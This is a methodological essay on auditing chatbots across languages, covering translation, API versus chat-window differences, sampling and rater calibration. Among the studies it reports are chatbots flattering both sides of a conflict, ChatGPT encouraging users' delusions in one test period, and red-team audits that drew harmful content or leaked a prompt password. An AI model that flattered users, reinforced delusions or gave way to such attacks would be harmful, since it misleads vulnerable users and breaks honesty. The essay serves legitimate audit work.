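Dorer considers the team method better than back-translation and no more expensive. The research behind this judgement found that teams suggest more options and critique them in a more balanced way. This probably leads to better questionnaires, but it doesn't directly prove that the resulting data are more comparable. An audit group could reasonably use both, with back-translation as a quick check for slips after the team has finished.

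### When a faithful translation isn't enough

The ESS distinguishes translation from adaptation, which it defines as deliberately changing a question's content to suit another culture. Turning a noun into a verb because the grammar requires it is still translation. One ESS question asked whether people had worn or displayed a campaign badge or sticker, and a national team pointed out that its country used other political symbols. The central team replied that if flags or scarves were the usual symbols there, the question should mention those. National teams must get approval for such changes and document them.

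A prompt may need adapting even when it needs no translation. If a group in French-speaking Belgium reused the French prompt, the language would be correct, but Belgian municipalities put citizens on the electoral roll automatically, so the right answer would be that the voter needn't register. The prompt would then test whether the chatbot corrects a mistaken assumption, while in France it tests whether the chatbot knows the registration deadline. The Belgian group could serve much the same purpose by asking in which municipality someone who has just moved should vote.

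The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), which the International Test Commission publishes for psychological and educational tests, cover much more than wording. Of the 18 guidelines, three deal with conditions to settle beforehand, five with developing the test in the new language, four with confirming that the versions are equivalent, and six with administration, scoring and documentation.

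Government AI institutes ran into the limits of faithful translation in a joint safety test in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the intellectual property prompts concerned T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which was responsible for Cantonese, had the prompts translated into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The prompt was supposed to describe a violation, but Eliot died in 1965 and the copyright in his work expired under Canadian law on 1 January 2016, so the prompt did not describe a violation in Canada.

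The test would fail a chatbot that lawfully helped with such a request and pass one that needlessly refused. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, the same prompt would still work. A translator could not have solved this by choosing better words. The group that writes a shared question has to state its purpose ("ask for help copying a work that is still under copyright") so that each country can pick an author whose work its own law protects. The group also has to say where the imagined user lives, because the language alone doesn't show that.

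Names cause a similar difficulty. The institutes told their translators to leave proper names unchanged. Vij and colleagues later concluded that English names in a translated prompt mix languages unnaturally and can weaken the test, and they recommended adapting names, places and literary references. But the Cantonese team, which did translate names, found that the chatbots had trouble recognising the people named and sometimes gave completely irrelevant answers. If Cantonese speakers do write the names that way, those failures are also findings about the chatbots.

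Translated prompts can also differ in formality from what users write. The translators used formal Farsi, but native speakers may well write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. An accurate translation can therefore be a prompt that hardly any user would type.

Translation sometimes adds information that the original lacks because the target language's grammar requires it. "Am I still registered?" doesn't reveal the speaker's sex, but the written French must use *inscrit* for a man or *inscrite* for a woman. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, show how much such endings can reveal. They took stories and news items that chatbots had written about people in various jobs, deleted the names and the most obvious words for men and women, and trained a classifier to guess the main character's sex. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect,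 it scored 0.63–0.77 in English, 0.65–0.67 in Chinese and 0.96–0.99 in French. An audit group working in French could run a prompt in both forms or reword it to avoid both.

Another risk is that local names and references can make a chatbot seem to understand a culture when its answer merely contains the right names. Feng and colleagues also studied this, using 4,562 "cultural markers", such as *croissant*, Silicon Valley and the Moon Festival, from texts that 12 models had written in English, French and Chinese. On average, an AI scorer rated the markers as most relevant to the culture associated with the language of the text, so the models appear to adapt to each culture.

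Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify which of the three languages a marker came from. It was right 99 per cent of the time with the original wording, 72 per cent after they had translated the markers into English, and 56 per cent after they had also replaced the names with a neutral token. The first drop is unsurprising, since the original wording reveals the language. The second shows that names accounted for much of the difference that survived translation. Other differences remained, as 56 per cent is still well above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. But the classifier was tested on individual markers and not whole stories, and only 6.6 per cent of the stories and news items contained any markers.

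A rater in an audit who likes an answer because it mentions Paris or a *commune* may therefore be giving the chatbot credit for repeating details from the prompt. The Belgian group would do better to check whether the answer gives Belgian rules. It could also ask a second rater to judge a version of the answer without the place names.

### Errors in machine-translated tests

Cross-national surveys generally avoid machine translation, according to *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation* (Sorato and Zavala-Rojas, 2025), which examines whether that should change. Developers of AI benchmarks (large sets of test questions) routinely use it, because a team discussing five questions an hour could not get through tens of thousands.

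EU20 is a collection of five English benchmarks that its creators translated into 20 European languages with DeepL, a machine translation service. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) checked the translations and found some errors that had little to do with language. HellaSwag, one of the five benchmarks, asks a model to choose the best continuation of a passage. Of its 10,042 validation questions, 327 had empty answer options in at least one translation. DeepL seems to have had trouble with options that were sentence fragments. An empty option can make a question impossible to answer or far too easy.

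Another error affected ARC, a collection of science questions from school exams, divided into an easy set and a hard set. Testers often show a model a few solved examples before the real question. In English, these examples came from the same set as the question, but in all 20 translations they were a mixture of easy and hard. English scores are therefore not quite comparable with the others, even where the translation is flawless. Because of a third mistake, a few HellaSwag test questions appeared among the solved examples. Thellmann and colleagues calculated that this could have raised a score by only about 0.08 percentage points and decided against rerunning the tests.

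A neural network estimated the quality of the translated wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The median score for ARC was 0.97 or 0.98 in every language, while HellaSwag's ranged from 0.42 to 0.65. Longer texts tended to get lower scores, and HellaSwag's were the longest. Across the five benchmarks, German, Danish and Swedish typically scored about 0.87, compared with 0.75 for Latvian.

If a model does worse in Latvian than in German on these tests, it may be weaker in Latvian, or the Latvian questions may be worse. The quality scores can't show which, because the network that produces them may also be less accurate for Latvian. English questions contain no translation errors, so in the sum from the beginning, *T* is zero for English and probably above zero for the other languages. Translation errors will therefore mostly make models look worse in those languages than they are.

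Thellmann and colleagues also compared DeepL's translations with ChatGPT's in ten languages. DeepL's scored somewhat higher in all ten on ARC and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On HellaSwag, DeepL's scored higher in languages such as German and Hungarian, and ChatGPT's scored higher in Spanish, French and Romanian. A group that uses one service for all its languages may therefore favour some of them.

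Thellmann and colleagues recommend using automatic checks to decide what human reviewers should read first. An audit group with thirty prompts can read them all, but a short script that looks for empty fields, missing prompts and altered numbers or dates takes little effort and can catch errors that people tend to overlook after reading the same list five times.

### Several versions of the same questionnaire

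Auditors can check how much a translation affects their results more easily than survey researchers can, because they can put any number of translations and paraphrases of a question to the same chatbot. A person who has just answered a survey question will remember it when asked again in other words, and people fluent enough to answer in both languages may differ from everyone else. Survey researchers can give different wordings to different people, but that takes a larger sample.

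In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French. The questionnaire has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Eighteen statements count towards an economic score from left to right, 43 count towards a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, and one counts towards neither.

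The researchers sent each statement in a separate request, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and repeated the whole questionnaire four times. This gave them 3,711 usable answers out of a planned 3,720. Every answer is worth a fixed number of points, and the shift between Spanish and English for one model is

shift = (1 ÷ *c*) × Σ (average points in Spanish − average points in English)

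The sum runs over all the statements on an axis, and *c* is a scaling number, 8 for the economic axis and 19.5 for the social one. A positive shift means the model scored further to the right on the economic axis, or more authoritarian on the social one, in Spanish.

All five models were left of centre in every language, and all were on the libertarian side except GPT-3.5 in French. Their positions still varied a good deal between languages, though Qwen-2.5's hardly changed. On an economic scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), GPT-3.5 scored −5.7 in English, −3.5 in Spanish and −0.9 in French. Mistral Large was further left in Spanish (−6.6) than in English (−4.9).

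Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four were in the opposite order in Spanish from English on each axis. In French, four pairs were reversed on the economic axis and five on the social axis. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five of the ten pairs on average, so knowing the English ranking would have helped little in predicting the Spanish or French one.

These changes in order are less serious than they seem, because some models had nearly equal scores in English. The economic scores of the three GPT models were within 0.07 points of each other in English, and their order could easily change from one run to the next. But all four of the economic changes in Spanish came from Mistral Large, which was the least left-wing of the five models in English, at least 0.78 points from any other, and the most left-wing in Spanish.

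The same Spanish text moved one model 2.1 points to the right and another 1.7 points to the left, so the effect of a questionnaire may not cancel out even when ranking systems within one country. The Spanish ranking may fairly describe how the models answered that text, but it can't replace the English ranking, and a different Spanish text might have produced another order.

### A second translation and a paraphrase

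Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested whether the shifts between languages depended on a few statements or on the official translations. They drew new sets of statements at random from the questionnaire 10,000 times and recalculated each shift. Of 30 shifts (five models, two axes and three pairs of languages), 13 were robust, meaning that they stayed on the same side of zero in at least 90 per cent of the draws. The researchers also checked all 62 Spanish statements for changes in meaning before they looked at any answers. They flagged ten, and leaving those out did not reverse any of the robust shifts between Spanish and English.

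Next they had DeepL make fresh Spanish and French translations from the English. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version, but 12 of the 13 robust shifts kept their direction and stayed robust. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift between English and Spanish, which shrank from −1.7 to −1.2. This is fairly strong evidence that the official translations were not the main cause of the shifts. Six other shifts became robust with the new translation, so the choice of translation still affected which differences the researchers would have reported.

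For the last test, the researchers used back-translation to reword the questionnaire rather than to check a translation. They had DeepL translate each of the three language versions into German and back, which changed 53 English, 57 Spanish and 59 French statements. The table gives the economic shift from English to Spanish for each version of the questionnaire.

| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation | Reworded versions |
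|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

GPT-3.5's shift of 2.1 points persisted with a new translation but disappeared when the researchers changed the wording in both languages. With the new wording, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5, which had barely differed between the two languages, came out further to the left in Spanish. Only Mistral Large gave much the same result each time.

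The reason may lie largely in the English. Rewording the English statements alone moved four of the models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and four of the gaps in the table changed by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The researchers couldn't have discovered this from the new Spanish translation, because they compared it with the same English text as before. A chatbot's answers can depend as heavily on the wording of the English original as on the translation, though auditors tend to treat the English as fixed and the translations as the source of error.

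Translating the statements into German and back may also have changed what some of them meant, which might be why GPT-3.5's shift vanished. Having a person paraphrase them carefully would have been a cleaner test. The differences between French and English held up better. After the rewording, GPT-3.5 was still 2.6 points further right in French than in English, down from 4.8, and GPT-5.2 was further left in French in all three versions.

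Finally, Levy Yeyati and colleagues tried another questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. The models' scores again differed between languages, but often in different ways than before. GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right in Spanish, while GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large moved to the left. The researchers conclude that a political score applies only to a particular questionnaire in a particular language, and can't be read as a property of the model itself. Mistral Large comes closest to an exception, since it moved to the left in Spanish with every version and both questionnaires.

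### A study that found few differences

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They tested models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on 239 statements from voting advice applications, the websites that match voters with parties. Overall, the models' opinions hardly differed between languages, except on a few issues such as environmental protection, which the models supported somewhat more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. When the researchers trained the models towards a political view using only English material, the models' answers shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages.

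The choice of languages can't explain the disagreement, because both studies included English, Spanish and French, but the choice of models might. Weeber and colleagues started with fifteen models and kept the six that met their criteria for robust answers. A model that changes its answer when the wording changes slightly is probably also more likely to change it with the language, so this screening may have removed some of the models whose answers would have differed most between languages. The screening was sensible for a study of whether models hold opinions at all, but an audit group has to test the chatbots people use, including the erratic ones.

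The questionnaires also differ. With 239 statements, odd reactions to a few have little effect on the average. On the Political Compass, five of the 18 economic statements accounted for 57 per cent of the movement between Spanish and English. Statements for voting advice also tend to be about specific policies, while many on the Political Compass are general and rather loaded, so their wording may matter more.

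The two sets of results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study, scores shifted by an average of about 0.8 points on each axis between Spanish and English, roughly a tenth of the range of all the scores. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is broadly left-wing in both languages could fairly call that small, but it was enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

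Two other studies, both cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, leave the question open. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) gave the Political Compass to fifteen models in 33 languages. The scores spread about two and a half times as widely when they changed the language as when they told the model to answer as a citizen of another country. But they used a single machine translation for each language, so some of that spread may be translation error. Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models in fourteen languages and found that the larger models' results differed between more pairs of languages. If that holds more widely, tests of small models could understate how much the big commercial ones vary between languages.

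### How to spend a limited number of answers

The political questionnaires were easy to score because the models answered with a single number. When people have to read every answer, a group may be able to mark only ten answers per question from each chatbot. It then has to choose between running one wording ten times and running several wordings a few times each.

Say that the fault rate on a question varies from one wording to another with a standard deviation of *w*, and that single answers to the same wording vary with a standard deviation of *r*. If the group uses *k* wordings and runs each one *n* times, the standard error of its estimate for that question is

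√(*w*² ÷ *k* + *r*² ÷ (*k* × *n*))

Suppose *w* is 20 percentage points and *r* is 40. The standard error is about 24 points for one wording run ten times, 15 for five wordings run twice each, and 14 for ten wordings run once each. All three use ten answers, but repeating a wording does not reduce the first term.

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra wordings, and TRAPD already produces two drafts of each question. The French group could run both drafts if the reviewer agrees that they mean the same thing and that a voter might type either one. The group that writes the English prompt should also prepare two versions, which gives four comparisons between French and English for each question. If French does worse in all four comparisons across the whole list of questions, the wording is unlikely to be the reason.

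## Testing the same system under the same conditions

Two groups can agree on every word of a prompt and still test different products that have the same name. These differences make up *C*, the effect of test conditions, in the sum from the beginning.

### Which ChatGPT?

In August 2026, free users of ChatGPT got a model called GPT-5.6 Luna, while Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). A group with a subscription and a group without one would both have written "ChatGPT" in their reports. The default model also changes over time, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported on 24 November that GPT-6.2 was already replacing GPT-5.6.

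The model can even change during a session. When GPT-5.5 was current, Plus and Go subscribers could send it 160 messages every three hours, and after that a smaller "mini" model took over, according to OpenAI's help page. A group that entered 200 prompts within three hours would have got the last 40 answers from the smaller model. If the group tested one language at a time, the last language could look worse because of the change in model.

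Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, ran into a similar problem in Canada. They tried to get chatbots to produce harmful content in the chat window and through the application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts directly to a model. With ChatGPT, they succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts through the API and 38 per cent in the chat window. But the chat window mostly ran GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5, while the API test used GPT-5.3-chat. They therefore can't tell whether the chat window's lower rate came from better safeguards in the public product or from a different model.

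Sometimes the question determines which product answers. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) selected ChatGPT's health mode for 50 medical questions, but it switched on for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health.

### The chat window and the API

Auditors like the API because a script can send thousands of prompts through it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through the chatbot interfaces. Across nine benchmarks, the systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Chatbot companies put hidden instructions in front of what a user types, so the researchers added publicly circulating copies of these to the API prompts for five of the systems. The average size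 of the gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4.

A group can't correct its API results by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the gap between the API and the chat window differs in size and direction from model to model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, described personal conflicts to four chatbots, once from each side. DeepSeek told both sides they were in the right in 82 per cent of cases through the API and 43 per cent in the chat window. ChatGPT did so 24 percentage points more often in the chat window. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a test of how readily models endorse pseudo-science, GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 and 35.7.

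The difference between the chat window and the API can also reverse when the model changes. Pu and colleagues found that 98 per cent of GPT-5.3's answers in the chat window invited the user to continue the conversation, against 71 per cent through the API. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67 per cent in the chat window and 99 per cent through the API. A correction based on GPT-5.3 would therefore have made the results for GPT-5.4 less accurate.

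Systems rank in much the same order through the API and the chat window only when their scores are far apart. Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared the two rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The result was 0.96 on a test where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 per cent, but 0.11 on one where they all fell between 92 and 96 per cent. Four of the six chatbots in ISD's American election audit had nearly equal scores in English, so their order could well be different for people using the apps. Groups that want to describe what the public sees should test the public product, and no one should compare API results for one system or language with chat window results for another.

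### Location and account history

Chatbots don't all get a user's location from the same source. *Location, Location, Generation* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) put 300 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini and compared the websites they cited. Each question was asked twice in each setting to measure how much the citations varied when the setting stayed the same. ChatGPT's citations changed with the city declared in the request, but not with the country of the internet connection. The declared location had no effect on Gemini's citations, which changed with the country of the connection instead, even for questions such as which robot vacuum is best.

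A group in Brussels that uses a VPN to appear to be in Greece might change Gemini's answers but not ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT had no declared location, it cited much the same kinds of sources as it did for a user in the United States, which is a poor default for an audit in Europe. Chen and Koudas used the API and mostly small models, so the apps may behave differently. A group can check by asking from two places about something nearby, such as the closest polling station.

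Account history can also affect a model's answers. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 Americans enter the same 13 prompts in their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 per cent of the time through the API, where they had no memory of earlier chats, and 35 per cent of the time in people's accounts. Some of that difference may come from the chat interface rather than memory. Still, a new account with memory turned off is the easiest condition for several groups to copy, and it shows what a new user would experience.

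### An election audit in ten languages

Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, studied how often chatbots refused to answer questions about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They regarded refusal as a safeguard because the chatbots often got election facts wrong. The researchers typed ten prompts about each election, in five languages, into the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Gemini refused 98 per cent of the time, while ChatGPT answered most of the prompts.

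An automated system sent Microsoft's Copilot 50 prompts about the European election and 50 about the American one in each of ten languages. Google Translate produced the translations and native speakers checked them. Each prompt was sent twice through Dutch internet addresses, for a total of 2,000 queries. Copilot refused 93 per cent of the English prompts about the European election but only 23 per cent of the Greek ones. For the American election, the rates ranged from 96 per cent in English to 20 per cent in German. Two groups testing "AI chatbots" in German, one with Gemini and the other with Copilot, would have come to nearly opposite conclusions.

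The Dutch addresses rule out location as the reason for the difference between English and Greek. But they also mean that the Greek results show how Copilot answered a Greek speaker in the Netherlands, and it may have answered voters in Greece differently.

Three months later, the researchers repeated 50 of the European prompts on Copilot in four languages. Refusals had dropped from 90 to 30 per cent in English and from 80 to 28 per cent in Polish. All four languages were now at roughly 30 per cent, close to the Dutch rate of 28 per cent in the first round. The researchers typed the prompts by hand this time, which may account for some of the change. If a Dutch group had tested in the first round and an English-speaking group in the second, they would have found almost no difference between the languages, although the gap in the first round was 62 percentage points.

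Copilot has changed many times since, so these percentages are weak evidence of how it behaves today. Stanusch and colleagues found the drop by chance, and an audit group that tests only once would not learn that its results were out of date.

### One answer per prompt

A chatbot may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, even when the product has not changed. Klem and Peters sent 1,000 prompts to each of four chat windows three times, in a new conversation each time, and had an AI model score the answers on three kinds of flattery. All three answers got the same score in 75.8 per cent of cases, and in the rest the score depended on which answer the researchers happened to get.

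In 15 of 16 comparisons between the chat window and the API, each of the three rounds led to the same conclusion when used alone. Single answers to a thousand different prompts can be good evidence about a chatbot, even though each answer is weak evidence about its own prompt.

If a chatbot gives a faulty answer to a prompt 30 per cent of the time, a group that asks once has a 70 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the group asks ten times, the standard error of its estimated failure rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10), or about 14 percentage points. With forty runs, the standard error falls to about 7 points.

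For an average over many prompts, the choice between more prompts and more repeats works like the earlier one between more wordings and more repeats. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the uncertainty in a form equivalent to

standard error = √((*b*² + *m* ÷ *R*) ÷ *N*)

*N* is the number of prompts and *R* the number of runs of each. *b* is the standard deviation of the fault rate across prompts, and *m* is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. If the average fault rate is 30 per cent and *b* is 0.3, *m* must be 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.3², or 0.12.

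| Prompts | Runs of each | Answers to mark | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 8.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 5.8 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 3.6 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.6 |

Asking sixty prompts once gives about as precise a result as asking thirty prompts ten times, with a fifth as many answers to mark. However often the group repeats its thirty prompts, the standard error stays above 5.5 points, because a different thirty might have been harder or easier.

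Zhou and colleagues measured this limit for 16 models on 99 programming problems. For the typical model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14 per cent, because models usually solved a problem either every time or never. In the example above, repeats would narrow the margin by about a third, and questions put to a chatbot may be closer to that example.

Repeats also help more when groups compare languages on a fixed list of shared questions. If the claim is only about those thirty questions, *b* drops out, and the standard error for each language falls from 6.3 points with one run to 2.0 with ten. Two or three runs of every prompt are a sensible start because they show how much the answers vary and whether more repeats would help.

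### The test log

Another group can repeat a test only if it knows what the first one did. A log entry for the French prompt about moving house might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | *J'ai déménagé le mois dernier. Est-ce que je peux encore m'inscrire pour voter ?* First message in a new chat, nothing added |
| Time and run | 12 January 2027, 10:40 Paris time, run 2 of 3 |
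| Place | Lyon, French home connection, no VPN, location sharing off |
| Access | Website in Firefox |
| Account | Free plan, opened two days earlier, memory off, 14 messages sent in the past three hours |
| Version shown | No name on screen; saved a copy of the company's help page |
| Settings | Web search automatic, extra thinking off |
| Answer | Full text and screenshot, including any refusal or error message |
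| Sources | Every link, and whether the chatbot searched the web |

Some test conditions are easy to get wrong. Wang, Baumann and colleagues couldn't turn off web search in Gemini, so they began each prompt with an instruction not to use it. Anyone repeating their test needs that instruction as well as the question. Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's copy button left out a short introduction that users saw above the answer, so they had to select the whole text by hand.

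Auditors need to save the sources an AI system cites immediately, because it may not cite them again. When Pu and colleagues repeated a question under the same conditions, the two answers had only 17 or 18 per cent of their cited pages in common.

### A common testing window

Groups can reduce the effect of product changes by testing during the same short period, as the European broadcasters did over two and a half weeks in 2025. Pu and colleagues collected their main data between 1 and 22 April 2026, starting after one update to ChatGPT and finishing a day before the release of GPT-5.5. Outsiders seldom know release dates in advance, so a group may learn only afterwards whether a product changed during its tests.

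A model can also change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 without renaming it. Three days later, it removed several older models from ChatGPT but kept them in the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It compared API results from October 2025 with another team's from August, using the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest. In August, harmful behaviour such as encouraging a delusion was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. In October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar factor.

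Groups that use the API should choose a model name with a date in it, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, rather than one that ends in "latest". Users of the chat window can't choose a version this way, and a company may give different users different versions on the same day.

Coordinating the order of testing can help keep product updates from distorting comparisons. Wang, Baumann and colleagues collected data for eleven weeks, but they sent each prompt to the API and the chat window within seconds, so an update between two prompts would affect both. Audit groups could similarly all run questions 1 to 10 on Monday, 11 to 20 on Tuesday and 21 to 30 on Wednesday. They could also repeat three or four prompts every day. If those answers suddenly changed for every group, the product had probably changed too.

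### One central team or many local ones

A single team could run the tests in every language, using the same kind of account on the same days and keeping one log. Little besides the language would then differ, so this design is better for finding out whether a chatbot handles Greek worse than Dutch. Local testing is better for finding out whether people in Greece get worse answers than people in the Netherlands, because people's connections, their own accounts and the features available in their country are part of what that audit is trying to measure, and a central team would remove them.

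A central team can imitate some local conditions, but it has to know which signal each chatbot uses to detect them, and a chatbot may not treat a VPN address in a data centre like a Greek household's address. The workload is also a problem. Thirty prompts, each run three times on four chatbots, produce 360 answers per language, which take 12 hours at two minutes each. A local group can manage that, but ten languages would take a central team 120 hours. The team would want to automate the chat windows, which the companies' terms of service may forbid. Central testing also gives one organisation control over the whole audit, which partners may have good reason to resist.

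I would not expect either design to be enough for a coalition that wants to compare countries.

The groups can combine central and local testing. A central team runs all the shared questions, and each local group runs ten of them on the same days, using a new account and an ordinary local connection. Suppose the central team finds faults in 20 per cent of the Greek answers it gets to those ten questions, and the group in Athens finds faults in 32 per cent of its own. If that gap is larger than chance would explain, local conditions may be making the answers worse. The same people should mark both sets without knowing where each answer came from. Otherwise, the gap could simply be due to one team marking more strictly than the other.

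## Getting raters in different countries to judge alike

Once a group has collected its answers, somebody has to decide which ones are faulty, and raters in different countries may not be equally strict. Suppose that 30 per cent of a chatbot's answers are faulty in both Country A and Country B. Raters in Country A catch 90 per cent of the faulty answers and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the sound ones. Raters in Country B catch 70 per cent and wrongly flag 2 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 of them faulty, they would report:

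| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers caught | 270 | 210 |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged | 35 | 14 |
| Reported fault rate | 30.5% | 22.4% |

The chatbot looks 8 points worse in Country A, though it is equally bad in both places. In general, the reported rate is

*p* = *s* × *θ* + *f* × (1 − *θ*)

where *θ* is the true fault rate, *s* is the share of faulty answers that the raters catch, and *f* is the share of sound answers that they wrongly flag. A group that knows *s* and *f* can work backwards:

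*θ* = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

For Country B, this gives (0.224 − 0.02) ÷ (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.30. The correction dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges (language models that score other systems' answers), and it works the same way for human raters. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that *s* must be larger than *f*, meaning the rater must do better than guessing.

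The formula also shows that the effect of rater severity varies with a chatbot's true rate, although the sum at the beginning treated it as a fixed number of points for convenience. Country A's raters would report 13.5 per cent for a chatbot with a true rate of 10, and 56 per cent for one with a true rate of 60. They make the good chatbot look worse and the bad one look better. The two keep their order as long as the raters treat both alike, but Country A's raters would shrink a true gap of 50 points to 42.5, and Country B's would shrink it to 34.

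### What the correction costs

To estimate *s* and *f*, a group needs a calibration set, a collection of answers whose correct verdicts it has already settled by careful checking. It can mix these into the raters' ordinary work and count the mistakes. The estimates are uncertain, and the corrected rate inherits their uncertainty. Adapted to fault rates, Lee and colleagues' formula for its standard error is

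√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *θ*² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *m*₀) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Here *n* is the number of answers in the audit, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of faulty and sound answers in the calibration set. Suppose each group marks 360 answers and has 50 calibration answers of each kind. The correction raises the standard error from 2.2 to 4.8 points in Country B and from 2.4 to 4.1 points in Country A. The standard error of the difference between the countries is then 6.3 points. The correction removes a false gap of 8 points, but the groups could easily miss a real gap of the same size. Even with 200 calibration answers of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be 4.9 points, so it is better to make the raters more alike in the first place.

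Reusing error rates is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge two other models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, *s* − *f* was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, where 0 would mean the judge was guessing. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates could rank the wrong model higher with high confidence. An audit group that measures its raters on ChatGPT's answers should not assume that the same error rates hold for Gemini's, and it has even less reason to carry them over from English to Greek.

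### A marking guide and a trial run

Raters first need a scale that clearly defines each mark. "Serious fault" leaves much more open to interpretation than "would cause a voter who followed the advice to miss a deadline or go to the wrong place." Each point on the scale should include two or three real answers as examples, one of which only just qualifies.

Raters can judge similar answers differently when a marking guide doesn't define a boundary clearly, as the AI institutes' joint test in ten languages shows. Vij and colleagues describe similar answers in English and French about how a "rogue agent" might disable copyright enforcement. The English rater thought the answer too general to be of practical use, while the French rater thought it detailed enough. In other cases, a chatbot accidentally repeated a password from its prompt, which the Chinese rater counted as a successful attack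 and the English rater did not. An early summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), called for more detailed marking criteria and noted that reviewers differed even within one language.

Asking several simple questions can give more detail without a complicated scale. Japan's team asked whether an answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and combined the replies into three levels of harm. South Korea's team also thought that a plain yes or no lost too much detail.

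Categories can overlap as well. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested chatbots in 12 South Asian languages and gave annotators four labels, with definitions and examples. But the definition of "safe" included an appropriate refusal, and "refusal" was a separate label. Annotators were also told to choose "ambiguous" when unsure, but "unsafe" when an answer felt 60/40 unsafe. Two annotators could follow these instructions carefully and still label the same answer differently.

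A trial run can reveal such problems with little work. Each rater marks the same twenty answers alone, and then they all compare verdicts and discuss the differences. They rewrite the guide where it was unclear and try again with twenty new answers. The European broadcasters acknowledged that briefings and worked examples alone may not be enough.

The effects of training also wear off, and according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), raters' severity can drift over time and needs monitoring. Groups can mix a few answers from the first day into the last week's batch and check whether the verdicts have changed. South Korea's reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again.

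During the audit, two people should mark at least a sample of the answers without seeing each other's verdicts. This takes time, but a group with only one rater can't tell that person's habits from the chatbot's behaviour. In the joint test, Canada's institute had only one rater for the Telugu answers and one for the Farsi answers.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be misleadingly high when faults are rare, because two people who call nearly everything sound will agree most of the time even if neither has read the answers. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance:

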